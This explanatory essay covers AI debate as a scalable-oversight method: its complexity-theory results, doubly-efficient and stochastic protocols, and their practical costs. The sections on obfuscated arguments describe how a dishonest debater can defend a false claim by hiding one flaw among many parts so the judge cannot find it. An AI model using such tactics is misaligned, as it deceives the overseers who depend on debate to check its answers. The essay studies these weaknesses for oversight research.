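# Which questions AI debate can settle when the debaters have limited computing power

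## What is AI debate, and what does it promise?

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that are too hard for a person to judge unaided. Two AI systems argue over a question, and a judge, usually a human who knows less than either of them, decides which one wins. Developers can train the systems by rewarding the winner, in the hope that correct answers will come to earn more reward than false ones. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They were working on what researchers now call scalable oversight, the problem that training relies on human feedback, which gets less reliable as AI systems' work becomes too difficult for people to follow.

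In a debate, both AI systems see the question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum. Neither system has to lie, and both may give the same answer. Most of the later theory uses a version in which one system, Alice, proposes and defends an answer while the other, Bob, looks for flaws in it.

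*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses code review as its running example. Alice has written a large change to a piece of software, and an expert could not read through every such change the system produces in training. Bob claims that one function in Alice's change returns the wrong value on a certain input. Alice traces the function on that input and gets the right value. Bob disputes one step of the trace, a call to an outside library, claiming that the library does not behave that way. Alice points to the library's documentation. Bob replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one running in production. A human can now settle the matter quickly by looking up which version is in production, without understanding the rest of the code.

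The human judge in a debate follows only one line of an argument that could have branched at every step. The full reason why an answer is right may be a tree of points and counterpoints too big to show anyone, but Irving and colleagues argue that if each debater always makes its strongest available move, one path through the tree is evidence about the whole of it. A debater who drops one line of argument and starts another has therefore conceded the first, unlike in ordinary conversation. The approach rests on their central claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treat as an empirical question to be tested in each setting.

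### What a weak judge can check

It is hard to prove anything about a human being, so theorists represent human judgment with a simpler object. In most recent work this is an oracle, a box that takes one small question and returns yes or no, such as whether the production server runs a given version of a library. A protocol, meaning the rules of a particular debate game, allows questions to the box but gives no access to how it decides. The debaters may also consult the box, which *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) interprets as their learned ability to predict what a human would say, so that only the judge's own questions take human time. The theorems mostly assume that the box's answers are correct. Whether real people judge well enough is a separate, serious question.

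"Weak" needs a definition as well. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of n, the length of its input. With n = 100, an algorithm that takes n³ steps needs a million of them, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, which is out of reach for any computer. Theorists count the first kind as feasible and the second as infeasible. This is a crude line, but it lets them sort yes-or-no questions into classes, and four of these come up constantly in work on debate:

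- P contains the questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time, for instance whether a given number is prime.
- NP contains the questions where every "yes" has a certificate, a short piece of evidence that lets anyone check the answer in polynomial time. Take a logical formula and ask whether some way of setting its variables to true or false makes the whole formula true: the certificate is the setting.
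- coNP is the mirror image, where every "no" has a certificate. Ask whether the formula comes out true under *every* setting, and a single setting that fails is proof that it does not.
- PSPACE contains the questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Whether the first player can force a win at Go, with a cap on the number of moves, is one of them.

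PSPACE includes the other three. Most researchers believe it is vastly larger, although nobody has proved that it is larger even than P.

### Why taking turns reaches so far

Irving and colleagues asked what a polynomial-time judge could settle with more and more help. (Their judge was any polynomial-time algorithm H, which came before the oracle version.) A judge working alone can settle the questions in P. If one AI system may hand over evidence, the judge can check certificates, and this gives NP. Now add an opponent. Alice makes a statement x, Bob replies with y, and the judge rules on the question q. Against a perfect opponent, Alice wins only if

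∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, if there exists an x that stands up to every possible y. The "there exists" comes from Alice, who needs only one good move. The "for all" comes from Bob, because a Bob who plays perfectly will find the damaging reply if there is one. So the judge sees one reply and gets the benefit of having checked them all.

Each further turn adds another "there exists" or "for all" to the formula, and the class of questions grows by a step. When the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the class becomes PSPACE. The 2018 theorem is that, for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate of polynomially many steps gives the right answer. The proof takes two lines because it relies on the textbook fact that every PSPACE problem has an equivalent formula of this alternating kind.

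The textbook fact comes from a halving trick that several later protocols also use. Suppose Alice claims that a very long computation ends in a certain state. She writes down the state at the halfway point. If the claimed ending is wrong, there must be a mistake in the first half or the second, and Bob says which. Alice then gives the state at the midpoint of that half, and they continue. After 100 rounds, they have narrowed a computation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps to a single step, which the judge checks. The states Alice writes down must be short, so the computation's memory must be polynomial, but its running time can be exponential.

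Counting works in the same way, as a small example shows. There are six primes below 16. Suppose Alice says there are seven, with four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. The judge checks that 4 + 3 = 7. Bob points to the upper half, which really contains only two. Alice has to split her false three, and says there is one from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob points to 12–15. Alice says there is one in 12–13 and one in 14–15, and Bob points to 14–15. Alice must now name one of these as a prime. She says 15, and the judge, who until now has only added small numbers, finds that 15 is 3 × 5. For numbers up to 2ⁿ this takes n rounds, while the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite for an exact count takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps. The corresponding protocol for computations requires every step to be deterministic. If steps involve chance, a dishonest Alice could choose outcomes that look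 plausible one at a time but are extremely improbable together, and Irving and colleagues left that case open.

The judge can do far less work still. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits of the question and the debate a judge has to read. For every problem in PSPACE, this number grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, so doubling the length adds at most a constant number of bits. To achieve this, Alice writes out the computation that the judge would have performed, Bob points to one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

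All of this assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and the results depend heavily on that assumption. Irving and colleagues called the complexity results analogies only, and did not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. In the prime-counting game, Bob had to know at every split which half Alice had miscounted. That is trivial below 16, but for numbers with hundreds of digits it would mean counting primes across ranges that no computer can cover. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that the 2018 result requires Bob to determine directly which of Alice's parts are flawed, and that this may be far harder than producing the parts was.

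Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, doubt that superhuman AI will resemble the theorem's debaters. On a widely held view of physics and computing, a quantum computer can efficiently simulate any machine that anyone could build, so even a very capable system is unlikely to solve the worst cases of the hardest problems in NP, let alone those in PSPACE. When a system seems to do so (they mention AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins), they think it has probably learned something about the cases that occur in nature. They also object that training may never find a winning strategy, even if one exists. This second objection seems to me more far-reaching, since it would also apply to a theorem about debaters with modest computing power.

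### Soundness and completeness

A debate protocol's guarantee has two parts. Soundness means that a false claim loses, whatever its defender does. Completeness means that a true claim wins when Alice defends it honestly, whatever her opponent does. When the outcome depends partly on chance, the guarantee is stated in probabilities. In the 2023 definition by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the judge accepts a true claim with probability at least c and a false one with probability at most s, where c is above one half and s is below it. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict then makes both kinds of error less likely.

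Neither soundness nor completeness is useful alone, since a judge who always rules for Bob gives perfect soundness and one who always rules for Alice gives perfect completeness. People often say that debate "stays sound" when they mean that it keeps both properties, but the two failures do different harm. When soundness fails, the judge accepts a false answer and training rewards the system that gave it. When completeness fails, a true answer loses. Nobody is misled about the answer, but debate is no use on that question, and a system that keeps losing with true answers doesn't learn to give them.

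Much of the later disagreement about debate is over whether soundness or completeness fails. Suppose Bob is confident that a claim is false but cannot find the mistake. If the rules award the win to Alice, soundness fails. If they award it to Bob because of his suspicion, completeness fails, because a dishonest Bob can profess the same suspicion about a true claim. The prover-estimator protocol, which first appeared in 2025 (the 2026 paper is a revised version), favors soundness. Brown-Cohen and colleagues need the argument to be stable, meaning roughly that small errors in its parts have only small effects on its conclusion, but they need this "only for usefulness, not safety". Soundness therefore holds without stability, but completeness does not, so a true answer loses if the only arguments for it are unstable.

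### How much computing power the debaters have

Both halves of the guarantee also depend on the assumptions made about the debaters. Theorists have used three different assumptions, and results proved under one often fail under another.

The 2018 theorem and the result on how little the judge needs to read both assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Debate can settle the largest class of questions under this assumption, but no real system will satisfy it.

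In their 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead limited the honest debater to polynomial time and left the dishonest one unlimited. They see this as a formal version of the idea that telling the truth should be easier than lying. The guarantee is strong because it protects an honest debater with modest computing power against a dishonest one with any amount. But it covers fewer questions, only those for which someone could write out the entire argument in a form that a human could check, given enough time.

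The remaining assumption is that both sides have comparable limits, which can be defined in more than one way. In the prover-estimator paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure Bob's computation relative to Alice's. For every strategy a dishonest Alice might use, there must be a Bob who holds her to a low score, on average over the questions, with only moderately more computation than she uses. Their completeness condition is stronger, because an honest Alice wins however much computation Bob uses. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) gives a weaker definition, in which both conditions need to hold only against opponents with limited time and a limited number of oracle queries, and the chance of error may rise with those limits.

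Training would normally give the two debaters comparable limits. Irving and colleagues noted in 2018 that debate relies on the two sides being roughly matched in strength, and that developers can arrange this by having one model play both. The two copies then share blind spots as well as abilities. This lets one copy make what researchers call an obfuscated argument, a false argument that both copies know is flawed although neither can find the flaw. In that case, the 2018 guarantee no longer applies.

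## Why does the promise fail when both debaters have limited computing power?

In the prime-counting game, Bob won because at every split he could point to the half that Alice had miscounted. A debater with unlimited computing power can always do this, but one with limited computing power may know that Alice's claim is false without knowing which part is wrong.

Suppose Alice claims that 91 is prime. Bob can refute her without finding a factor. By Fermat's little theorem, 2^(p−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any prime p other than 2. Bob works out the remainder of 2⁹⁰ when divided by 91. Since 2¹² is 4,096, or 45 × 91 + 1, it leaves a remainder of 1. And 2⁹⁰ is (2¹²)⁷ × 2⁶, so it leaves the same remainder as 2⁶, which is 64. The remainder would be 1 if 91 were prime, so 91 is composite. The test takes little computation even for large numbers. For a number with 2,048 binary digits,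 it takes about two thousand rounds of squaring and taking a remainder.

Alice defends her claim anyway. A composite number always has a factor no bigger than its square root, which for 91 is about 9.5, so she only has to rule out the numbers from 2 to 9. She says there is no factor from 2 to 5 or from 6 to 9. Bob picks one of these intervals and Alice splits it in two. After three splits a single number is left, and the judge checks whether it divides 91. Of the eight numbers, only 7 does, so Bob wins only if his choices lead to 7. Otherwise the judge finds no factor, and Alice has successfully defended a false claim.

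Bob would never lose this way over 91, because he can try all eight numbers before he chooses. With a number hundreds of digits long, he can still run the test, but he can't try all the possible factors. He also has no other known way to choose well. If he could reliably tell which half of an interval contained the factor, he could keep halving until he reached it, and about a thousand halvings would factor a number with 2,048 binary digits. So if Bob could always win this debate, he would have an efficient method of factoring, and nobody has published one.

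The best public results are far short of that size. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reports that in September 2026 an Anthropic researcher factored RSA-896, which has 896 binary digits, using the company's Claude model and idle graphics processors. The previous record, RSA-260, has 862. Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, estimates that factoring a number of 2,048 binary digits would take roughly ten billion times as much work as RSA-260, assuming factoring algorithms don't improve and no useful quantum computer appears. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, so the example rests on decades of failure to find a fast method.

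### Bob's chances if he guesses

Alice's defense is a decomposition. She splits her claim into q parts, then splits whichever part Bob picks, and does this d times in all. Researchers call q the width and d the depth. There are q^d final parts, of which the judge examines one. If only one of them is false and Bob can do no better than guess, he has to guess right at every split, and his chance of winning is

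(1/q) × (1/q) × … × (1/q) = 1/q^d.

For 91, with q = 2 and d = 3, Bob's chance is one in eight. With q = 10 and d = 3, it is one in a thousand. For a 2,048-bit number, Alice would need a little over 300 splits to get down to single numbers, splitting into ten each time. A debate of that length is quite manageable, but Bob has practically no chance in it.

Alice can also make sure that Bob can do no better than guess. Her intervals don't have to be equally long, so she can put each boundary where both debaters would think the factor equally likely to lie on either side.

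Repeating the debate doesn't help Bob, because he would need about as many debates as there are final parts, and by then the judge could have checked them all. Even a small rate of human error also hides the difference between a true claim and a false one. Suppose the judge gets one final check in a hundred wrong and Bob picks parts at random. Alice then loses 1% of her debates if her claim is true, and about 1.1% if one part in a thousand is false. Training on those results would barely favor the truth.

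### Hiding a flaw in other arguments

Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020), after running into it in debates between people over physics questions. In an obfuscated argument, a few flawed steps make the whole argument invalid, but there are too many steps for anyone to find a flaw with a simple search. Bob's best reply is that each step has a small chance of being flawed, which is a weak rebuttal.

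Researchers already knew that the best play in a debate might be too hard to compute. Barnes and Christiano observed that a dishonest debater can often create this situation on purpose, and they gave a general recipe for it in formal logic. Say that Alice wants to defend a false claim F. She chooses a statement A that both debaters think is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both A and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these assertions is false. If A is false, it is the first, and if A is true, it is the second, because otherwise F would be true. Bob can't tell which one is false unless he can find out whether A is true.

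Alice can repeat the trick at the next level. To defend A, she chooses another uncertain statement B and asserts "if B, then A" and "if 'if B, then A' is true, then A". Logicians count an "if … then" statement as true whenever its first part is false. Both of Alice's statements are true when A is true, but exactly one is false when A is false, and which one depends on B. She can treat "if A, then F" in the same way. Each level doubles the number of parts and leaves exactly one of them false, so ten levels hide one false statement among 1,024.

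A judge would find an argument made of random coin-flip statements very odd. But Barnes and Christiano also describe a version in ordinary language, in which Alice chooses subclaims that an honest debater might plausibly make. Each subclaim should probably be true if her answer is right, have about a 50% chance of being true if her answer is wrong, and be strong enough to support her answer if the judge accepts it. After many rounds, either she is defending something true, or she has collected so many false but plausible assumptions that she can argue for almost anything.

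Alice, the dishonest debater, does very little work, because she can say "no factor here" about any interval without checking it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this problem as a dishonest debater using an efficient strategy that forces the honest one to solve an intractable problem to win. Irving and colleagues' central hope was that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one, but here refuting it is much harder.

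Obfuscation also removes the reason for splitting questions up. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), a follow-up to the 2023 work on efficient debate, describes an AI system that solves a problem in a modest number of steps, some of which a human can't judge because they rely on shortcuts learned in training. Suppose there are 1,000 such steps, and each would take another 1,000 steps to spell out for a human. Writing everything out takes a million steps. In a debate, Alice writes her 1,000 steps, Bob disputes one, and she spells out only that one, for a total of 2,000. But if Bob doesn't know which step is wrong, he has to work through the human version of all 1,000 before choosing, which brings the total back up to a million.

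### Why the judge can't just reject these arguments

A judge can't simply distrust every argument in which Bob is sure of a flaw but can't find it, because a dishonest Bob can say the same about a true claim. Suppose the question had been about 97, which is prime. Its square root is about 9.8, so Alice again needs to rule out the numbers from 2 to 9, and she gives the same defense as she gave for 91. Bob, now the dishonest one, insists that 97 has a factor in that range but can't name it. If the debate ends at 8, the judge finds that 8 divides neither 91 nor 97. The same is true of every other number in the range except 7, which divides 91.

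With a thousand final parts, the two debates differ only in the one case in a thousand where Bob picks the false part. So whatever rule the judge follows, the chances of accepting the true claim and the false one differ by at most a tenth of a percentage point. A judge who accepts the true claim 90% of the time must accept the false one at least 89.9% of the time.

The judge has to give up either soundness or completeness. If the judge rules for Alice whenever Bob fails to find a flaw, Alice can win 999 times out of 1,000 with a false claim, and training rewards her for making it. If the judge rules for Bob whenever he says he is sure there is a flaw, Bob can defeat any long argument that would fail if one step were wrong. If the judge called a draw instead, a dishonest Bob could get one against any such argument, and Alice would have no reason to give the true answer.

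If the judge rejects fragile arguments, Alice at least has an incentive to look for a sturdier one, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that she needs to find only one. This is a large part of the case for giving up completeness, but the incentive doesn't help if no sturdier argument exists or if Alice can't find one.

Barnes and Christiano don't think the factoring example would defeat a debate. Bob could explain that his test has a short proof, while finding a factor is known to be hard, so failing to find a mistake in his argument is much stronger evidence that it is correct than failing to find one in Alice's. The judge could also refuse to consider any argument that lists intervals. But Barnes and Christiano couldn't find an equally clear warning sign in the dishonest arguments they constructed about physics. Those arguments were long, and a single mistake would have invalidated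 them, but the same was true of the honest arguments.

Another idea is to reject any argument that isn't the debater's real reason for believing the conclusion. This would rule out Alice's argument about the intervals, since she doesn't believe that 91 is prime. But an honest debater may fail the same test, because an expert often reaches an answer through instinct and shortcuts and has to construct a different, longer argument for somebody who doesn't share them.

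The debaters could also hold a second debate about whether Alice's argument is the kind that hides flaws. One objection, raised in the discussion below the post, is that Bob may not be able to justify his suspicion. After solving many physics problems, he may feel that Alice's approach is making things needlessly messy but have nothing else to show the judge. The second debate would help when he does have something to show, so this objection is weaker than the others.

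### What remains of the 2018 theorem

According to Barnes and Christiano, if the honest debater has limited computing power, debate can be relied on only for conclusions that someone could verify with that much computation. When the debaters run in polynomial time, the guarantee shrinks from PSPACE to MA, which is almost the same as NP except that the judge may make random choices while checking the certificate and has a small chance of being wrong. Barnes and Christiano had previously hoped that a debate could establish conclusions whose full arguments were exponentially long, provided a human could understand each step. But they note that if the whole argument must be short enough for a debater to write down and check, developers could have both debaters write out their arguments and run a model trained to imitate a human over every step.

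That may be too pessimistic for some questions, because it assumes that the flaw is as well hidden as a prime factor, and factoring is unusual in this respect. A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that with a request such as "find me the best X", Alice often knows that more work would turn up a better answer. If Bob had more time than she did, he could do that work and win. Factoring has no partial progress of this kind, so moderately more time doesn't help him.

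Barnes and Christiano also identify two kinds of argument that a judge could still trust, because a random search would expose a false one. Some arguments are small enough that the debaters would find even a single flaw. Others are robust enough that the conclusion is wrong only if many steps are wrong. Otherwise, they conclude, researchers must either find a way to trust what models have learned from training data without checking it by debate in each case, or find a restricted class of arguments whose flaws debaters can reliably find. Which features of a question guarantee that nobody can defend a false answer with an argument whose flaw neither debater can find?

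## What if the honest side can write out its whole argument?

In the factoring example, Alice defended her claim with statements such as "no factor from 6 to 9", and for a large number neither debater could tell which of these statements was false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid this in their 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate by limiting what Alice may assert. The debaters and the judge all know a procedure for answering the question, and Alice claims only that this procedure ends in "yes". She writes out the transcript, a record of every step in the procedure. Bob picks one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks that step.

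As a small example, Fermat's test finds the remainder when 2⁹⁰ is divided by 91 and gives the answer "yes" if it is 1. A quick way is to build up the exponent through 1, 2, 5, 11, 22, 45 and 90, squaring the last remainder each time and doubling the result when the new exponent is odd. The remainders are 2, 4, 32, 46, 23, 57 and 64, so the answer is "no".

Suppose Alice claims "yes" and writes 2, 4, 32, 46, 23, 27, 1. Her last step is correct, because 27² is 729, or 8 × 91 + 1. Bob runs the procedure himself and finds that his list first differs from hers at the sixth entry. The judge squares 23, doubles the result to get 1,058, and divides by 91. The remainder is 57 instead of 27, so Alice loses.

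Bob can do this with any false transcript by finding the first entry that differs from his own. Alice's earlier entries all agree with his, so they are right, and the entry that differs can't follow from them. The search takes him about as long as running the procedure once.

Unlimited computing power wouldn't help a dishonest Alice. It might let her pick the most confusing place for a false entry, but she has to put one somewhere. If every entry followed from the earlier ones, her list would be the real transcript, which ends in 64. Unlimited power also wouldn't help a dishonest Bob when Alice's claim is true, since every step of a correct transcript passes the check.

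The choice of procedure matters a great deal. For a number with 2,048 binary digits, the transcript of Fermat's test has about two thousand entries. A transcript that tries every possible factor would have about 2¹⁰²⁴, far more than anyone could write. In the factoring debate, Alice was in effect claiming a result for this longer transcript without producing it. (A few composite numbers, such as 341, also leave a remainder of 1 in Fermat's test, but other polynomial-time procedures settle primality for certain.)

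### Sparing the judge

A transcript may be short enough for the debaters to write but too long for the judge to read. Let T be the number of steps in the procedure and S the number of bits of memory it uses. If S is small, the halving trick from the 2018 proof solves this problem. Bob repeatedly picks the half that contains the mistake until only one step is left for the judge to check.

In the 2018 protocol, the computation could take exponentially many steps, so Bob needed unlimited power to know which half to choose. Here the number of steps, T, is polynomial, so Bob can run each half from the starting state Alice gave and compare the result with the end state she claimed. Each round covers half as many steps as the last, so he runs about 2T steps in all. For a computation of a million steps with 10,000 bits of memory, the judge reads about 20 states, or 200,000 bits, and asks a person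 at most one question.

If S is large, even one state may be too much to read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues handle this case with cross-examination, which means questioning a fresh copy of a debater that has not seen the rest of the debate. Barnes and Christiano introduced the idea in 2020 for debaters with unlimited computing power. Without cross-examination, a dishonest Alice who knew which step Bob had disputed could adjust her account of the earlier entries until that step looked right. A fresh copy doesn't know which step is disputed, so it can't tailor its answers to the objection. Developers can easily set this up with language models by deleting the earlier messages from the model's input.

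Cross-examination also lets the judge read only part of the transcript. Alice writes all of it, Bob gives the positions of one step and the entries it depends on, and the judge reads only those. The judge's work then depends on the length of one question to a human (l bits), hardly at all on T, and not at all on S. This works for any polynomial-time procedure, including one that consults human judgement thousands of times.

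Brown-Cohen and colleagues have in mind tasks such as drafting a contract. A single misplaced comma can cost millions, so every passage must be right, but no developer can pay lawyers to read a whole contract for each training example. In a debate, the lawyers see only the passage that Bob disputes, so the number of sentences they read doesn't grow with the length of the contract.

Debate still has an advantage over the alternative that Barnes and Christiano described, in which a model trained to imitate a human checks every step. In debate, a real person decides the disputed step, and the debaters use their predictions of human judgement only to choose what to write and what to dispute. If Alice predicts wrongly and Bob predicts correctly, the person corrects her. If both make the same wrong prediction, Bob doesn't object and the error goes unnoticed. Such shared errors are quite possible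 when the debaters are copies of one model.

People take part only during training. When the finished system answers a real question, Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still run the debate and would trust Alice's answer as long as Bob points out no flaw. The reliability of these answers therefore depends on how well Bob has learned to object.

### When people disagree

So far the human judge has given a definite yes or no to every small question. But people disagree about, for example, whether a contract clause is ambiguous or a study is badly designed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore model a human judgement as the answer of a randomly chosen person. The procedure then ends in "yes" with some probability, which Alice claims is at least 2/3. The protocol only has to distinguish cases where she is right from cases where the probability is below 1/3.

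In 2018, Irving and colleagues left open how to handle procedures with random steps, because a dishonest Alice could rig the outcomes. The new protocol prevents her from choosing them. Each step records a "yes" or "no", and Alice states only the probability of a "yes" given the earlier entries. A copy of Alice and a copy of Bob then each supply a random number between 0 and 1, without seeing the other's. The debaters add the two numbers and subtract 1 if the total is 1 or more. The entry is "yes" if the result is at most Alice's probability.

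For example, suppose Alice's probability is 0.75 and the two numbers are 0.62 and 0.81. They add up to 1.43, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.43. That is below 0.75, so the entry is "yes". As long as at least one of the copies chooses its number at random, the result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so a dishonest debater can't bias it.

Bob may stop the debate at any step and claim that Alice's probability is wrong. The judge then puts that one question to many people and compares the share of "yes" answers with her probability. If Bob never stops the debate, the last entry decides it. A dishonest Bob gains nothing by waiting for a draw that favors Alice and then objecting, because the judge tests Alice's probability and ignores the draw. If her probability was accurate, Bob loses at least 98% of the time.

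Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a review of the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. A researcher gives the AI system a plan:

1. Search for studies of caffeine and learning in college students.
2. Leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw, and keep only randomized trials that measure final exam results after at least six weeks.
3. Combine the results with a statistical model that allows the true effect to differ between studies.
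4. Look for the reasons why the studies' results differ.

Alice follows this plan as the agreed procedure and records everything that bears on each decision, such as the passages that led her to include or exclude a study. Bob goes through the record. Suppose he objects to her excluding one study as flawed, and she has estimated a 3/4 chance that a person would see a clear flaw in it. The judge asks human raters only whether they see a clear flaw in that study. If the share who do is close enough to 3/4, Alice wins the debate, and otherwise Bob does. No human has to read the other studies or redo the statistics.

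### The K-Lipschitz condition

If probabilities only have to be "close enough", Alice can cheat in a new way. No sample of raters can measure a probability exactly, so she can shift every probability slightly in her favor, and Bob can't prove it. Over T steps, errors of about 1/T each can add up to a completely different result.

To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the procedure to be K-Lipschitz. Take the real population of judges O and any other imaginary population O′, and let δ be the largest difference between their chances of answering "yes" on any single question. The procedure is K-Lipschitz if

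|P(procedure says yes with O) − P(procedure says yes with O′)| < K × δ

for every input. So if every human answer shifts by at most one percentage point, the final probability shifts by less than K points. Any procedure of T steps meets the condition for a K of roughly T, but a K that large is useless here.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare two statistics about a group of people who answer a yes-or-no question: the average answer, and whether the number of "yes" answers is odd. Suppose 1,000 people are all certain to answer "no", and then each person's chance of saying "yes" rises to 0.1%. The average rises by 0.1 percentage points, but the chance of an odd number of "yes" answers rises from zero to 43%. K is about 1 for the average and about 1,000 for the odd-or-even question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that a procedure like the second is hardly worth running accurately, because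 tiny errors in the survey would ruin the result anyway.

A large majority vote falls in between, and its K depends on how close the vote is. If 60% of people would say "yes", each person's chance of saying "yes" has to fall by about ten points before the verdict changes, so K is about 10. At 51%, a fall of one point is enough, so K is about 100. The condition is related to stability, which the prover-estimator protocol requires, but stability concerns errors in the parts into which Alice splits a question.

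The number of human answers the judge needs grows with K². To stop Alice from slightly misstating her probabilities, the judge must measure the disputed one to within roughly 1/K, and halving a survey's error takes four times as many respondents. When K is about √T, settling one dispute takes about as many human answers as the procedure has steps. For a procedure of a million steps, this happens when K is about 1,000. The saving is substantial only if K is well below √T, and the most useful case is when K stays fixed as T grows.

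### What the protocol costs in practice

The count of human answers also contains a constant factor, which is large. The protocol sets d = 150K, rounded up, and the judge draws 192 × d² × log 100 answers to the disputed question. The logarithm is the natural one, about 4.605, because the proof's error bound is a power of e. At K = 1 this gives

192 × 150² × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million

answers to a single question. At K = 10 it is about 2 billion. Since the judge rules against Alice if her probability is off by 1/(4d), the share of raters who see a flaw in the caffeine study would have to be within 0.17 percentage points of 75%. With 1,000 raters, chance alone would typically move the result by 1.4 points.

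The constants come from the proof. Suppose Alice's claim is true and she estimates each probability honestly. With enough precision at each step, all her estimates are within 1/(8d) of the truth with probability at least 98%. If Bob objects, the judge's survey is also within 1/(8d) of the truth with probability at least 98%. When both are this accurate, they differ by less than 1/(4d) and Alice wins. If Bob doesn't object, the debate is a normal run of the procedure with slightly different human judges, and the K-Lipschitz condition limits the resulting change in the acceptance probability to K/d, or 1/150. The judge therefore accepts a true claim with probability at least 3/5.

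When the claim is false, an honest Bob makes his own estimate at each step and objects if it differs from Alice's by 1/(2d) or more. If she exaggerates by much more than this, he almost always notices and the judge almost always agrees with him. If she exaggerates by less, the K-Lipschitz condition again keeps the total effect below 1/150. Adding up the errors, the judge accepts a false claim with probability at most

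1/3 + 1/150 + 1/25 + 1/50 = 2/5.

Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, explains that the exact figures don't matter as long as the honest side wins more than half the time. This leaves room to make d much smaller than 150K. With d = 10K, the same proof still gives the judge at least a 54% chance of accepting a true claim and less than a 50% chance of accepting a false one, and the survey shrinks from 19.9 million answers to about 88,000. Replacing the proof's cruder bound with an ordinary polling formula would bring this below 10,000. However, the margin between true and false claims would be much narrower, so training would need more debates to tell them apart.

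The version of the paper published at ICML 2024, a machine-learning conference, has the same constants as the 2023 version. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* is a proof written in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step of a mathematical argument. It uses different constants, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers to trust the Lean constants if in doubt. The figure of 20 million therefore applies to the protocol printed in the paper, not the computer-checked version.

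The Lean proof differs from the paper in other small ways. It covers correctness and the number of questions put to human judges, but not memory, and its random draws come from outside the debate instead of from copies of the debaters. Its K-Lipschitz condition applies to one input at a time. This makes the theorem slightly stronger, because a clear-cut question keeps its low K even if the same procedure would be fragile on a less clear-cut one.

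The theorem saves no work for the caffeine review. Even with a thousand judgement calls, asking a hundred people about each one would take only 100,000 answers, while the printed protocol could take 20 million for a single disputed call. The review illustrates how the debate works, but at a hundred people per call it would need about 200,000 judgement calls before the theorem reduced the work.

The accuracy required of the debaters seems to me the bigger practical obstacle. At K = 1, an honest Alice should predict the share of people who would answer "yes" to within a twelfth of a percentage point. If she is off by half a point, Bob can beat her by objecting, even though her claim is true. In a procedure of a million steps, she is meant to reach this accuracy by simulating about 80 million human answers at every step. A language model might be able to state the probability directly, which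 would take far less computation, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it would be accurate enough. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with only an approximate idea of human judgement as an open problem.

### When Alice supplies the plan

In all these results the procedure is given. More often a developer will want the AI system to find a solution and defend it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues let Alice first state a solution, or a plan with a justification, and the debaters then hold the same debate over the procedure for checking it. In the caffeine example, the researcher would ask only whether caffeine improves learning, and Alice would write the plan and argue for each part of it. The checking procedure is to confirm that each step of the plan and its justification is clearly correct, and then carry out the plan.

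If Alice's answer is right, she gives a solution that passes the check, and the earlier results show that she can defend it. If her answer is wrong, no solution passes, so the transcript of the check must contain a mistake whatever she offers, and Bob can find it without a better solution of his own.

However, the theorem assumes that Alice already has the solution. It limits the time she needs to defend a solution but not the time she needs to find one, which may be far longer. For example, she could quickly defend the factors of a 2,048-bit number if somebody gave them to her. The results are also one-sided, because a solution can support the claim that something exists, but there is no such certificate for a claim that nothing of the kind exists.

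The table lists the resources each result requires, up to constant factors, for a procedure of T steps with S bits of memory, where l is the length of one question to a human.

| Result | Honest debater's work | Judge's work | Human answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cross-examination (Theorem 5.1) | T log T | S log T | constant |
| With cross-examination (Theorem 5.3) | T log T | l log T | constant |
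| Uncertain human judgement (Theorem 6.2) | K² T log T | K² + l log T | K² |
| Alice supplies the solution (Theorem 7.1) | T log T | l log T | constant |
| Alice supplies the solution, uncertain judgement (Theorem 7.2) | K² T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

The factor of log T arises because the debaters have to keep track of their position in the transcript. (The statement of Theorem 7.1 leaves it out, but its proof takes the costs over from Theorem 5.3.)

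### How little the judge has to read

The February 2026 paper on judge effort gives an exact figure, while the earlier results give only "a constant times log T". Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a computation as a circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine two bits into one. They prove that if the circuit has s gates, the judge needs to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob writes the number of one gate whose value he disputes. The judge reads that number, then Alice's values for the gate and its two inputs. For a million gates, Bob's number takes 20 bits, so the judge reads 23 bits.

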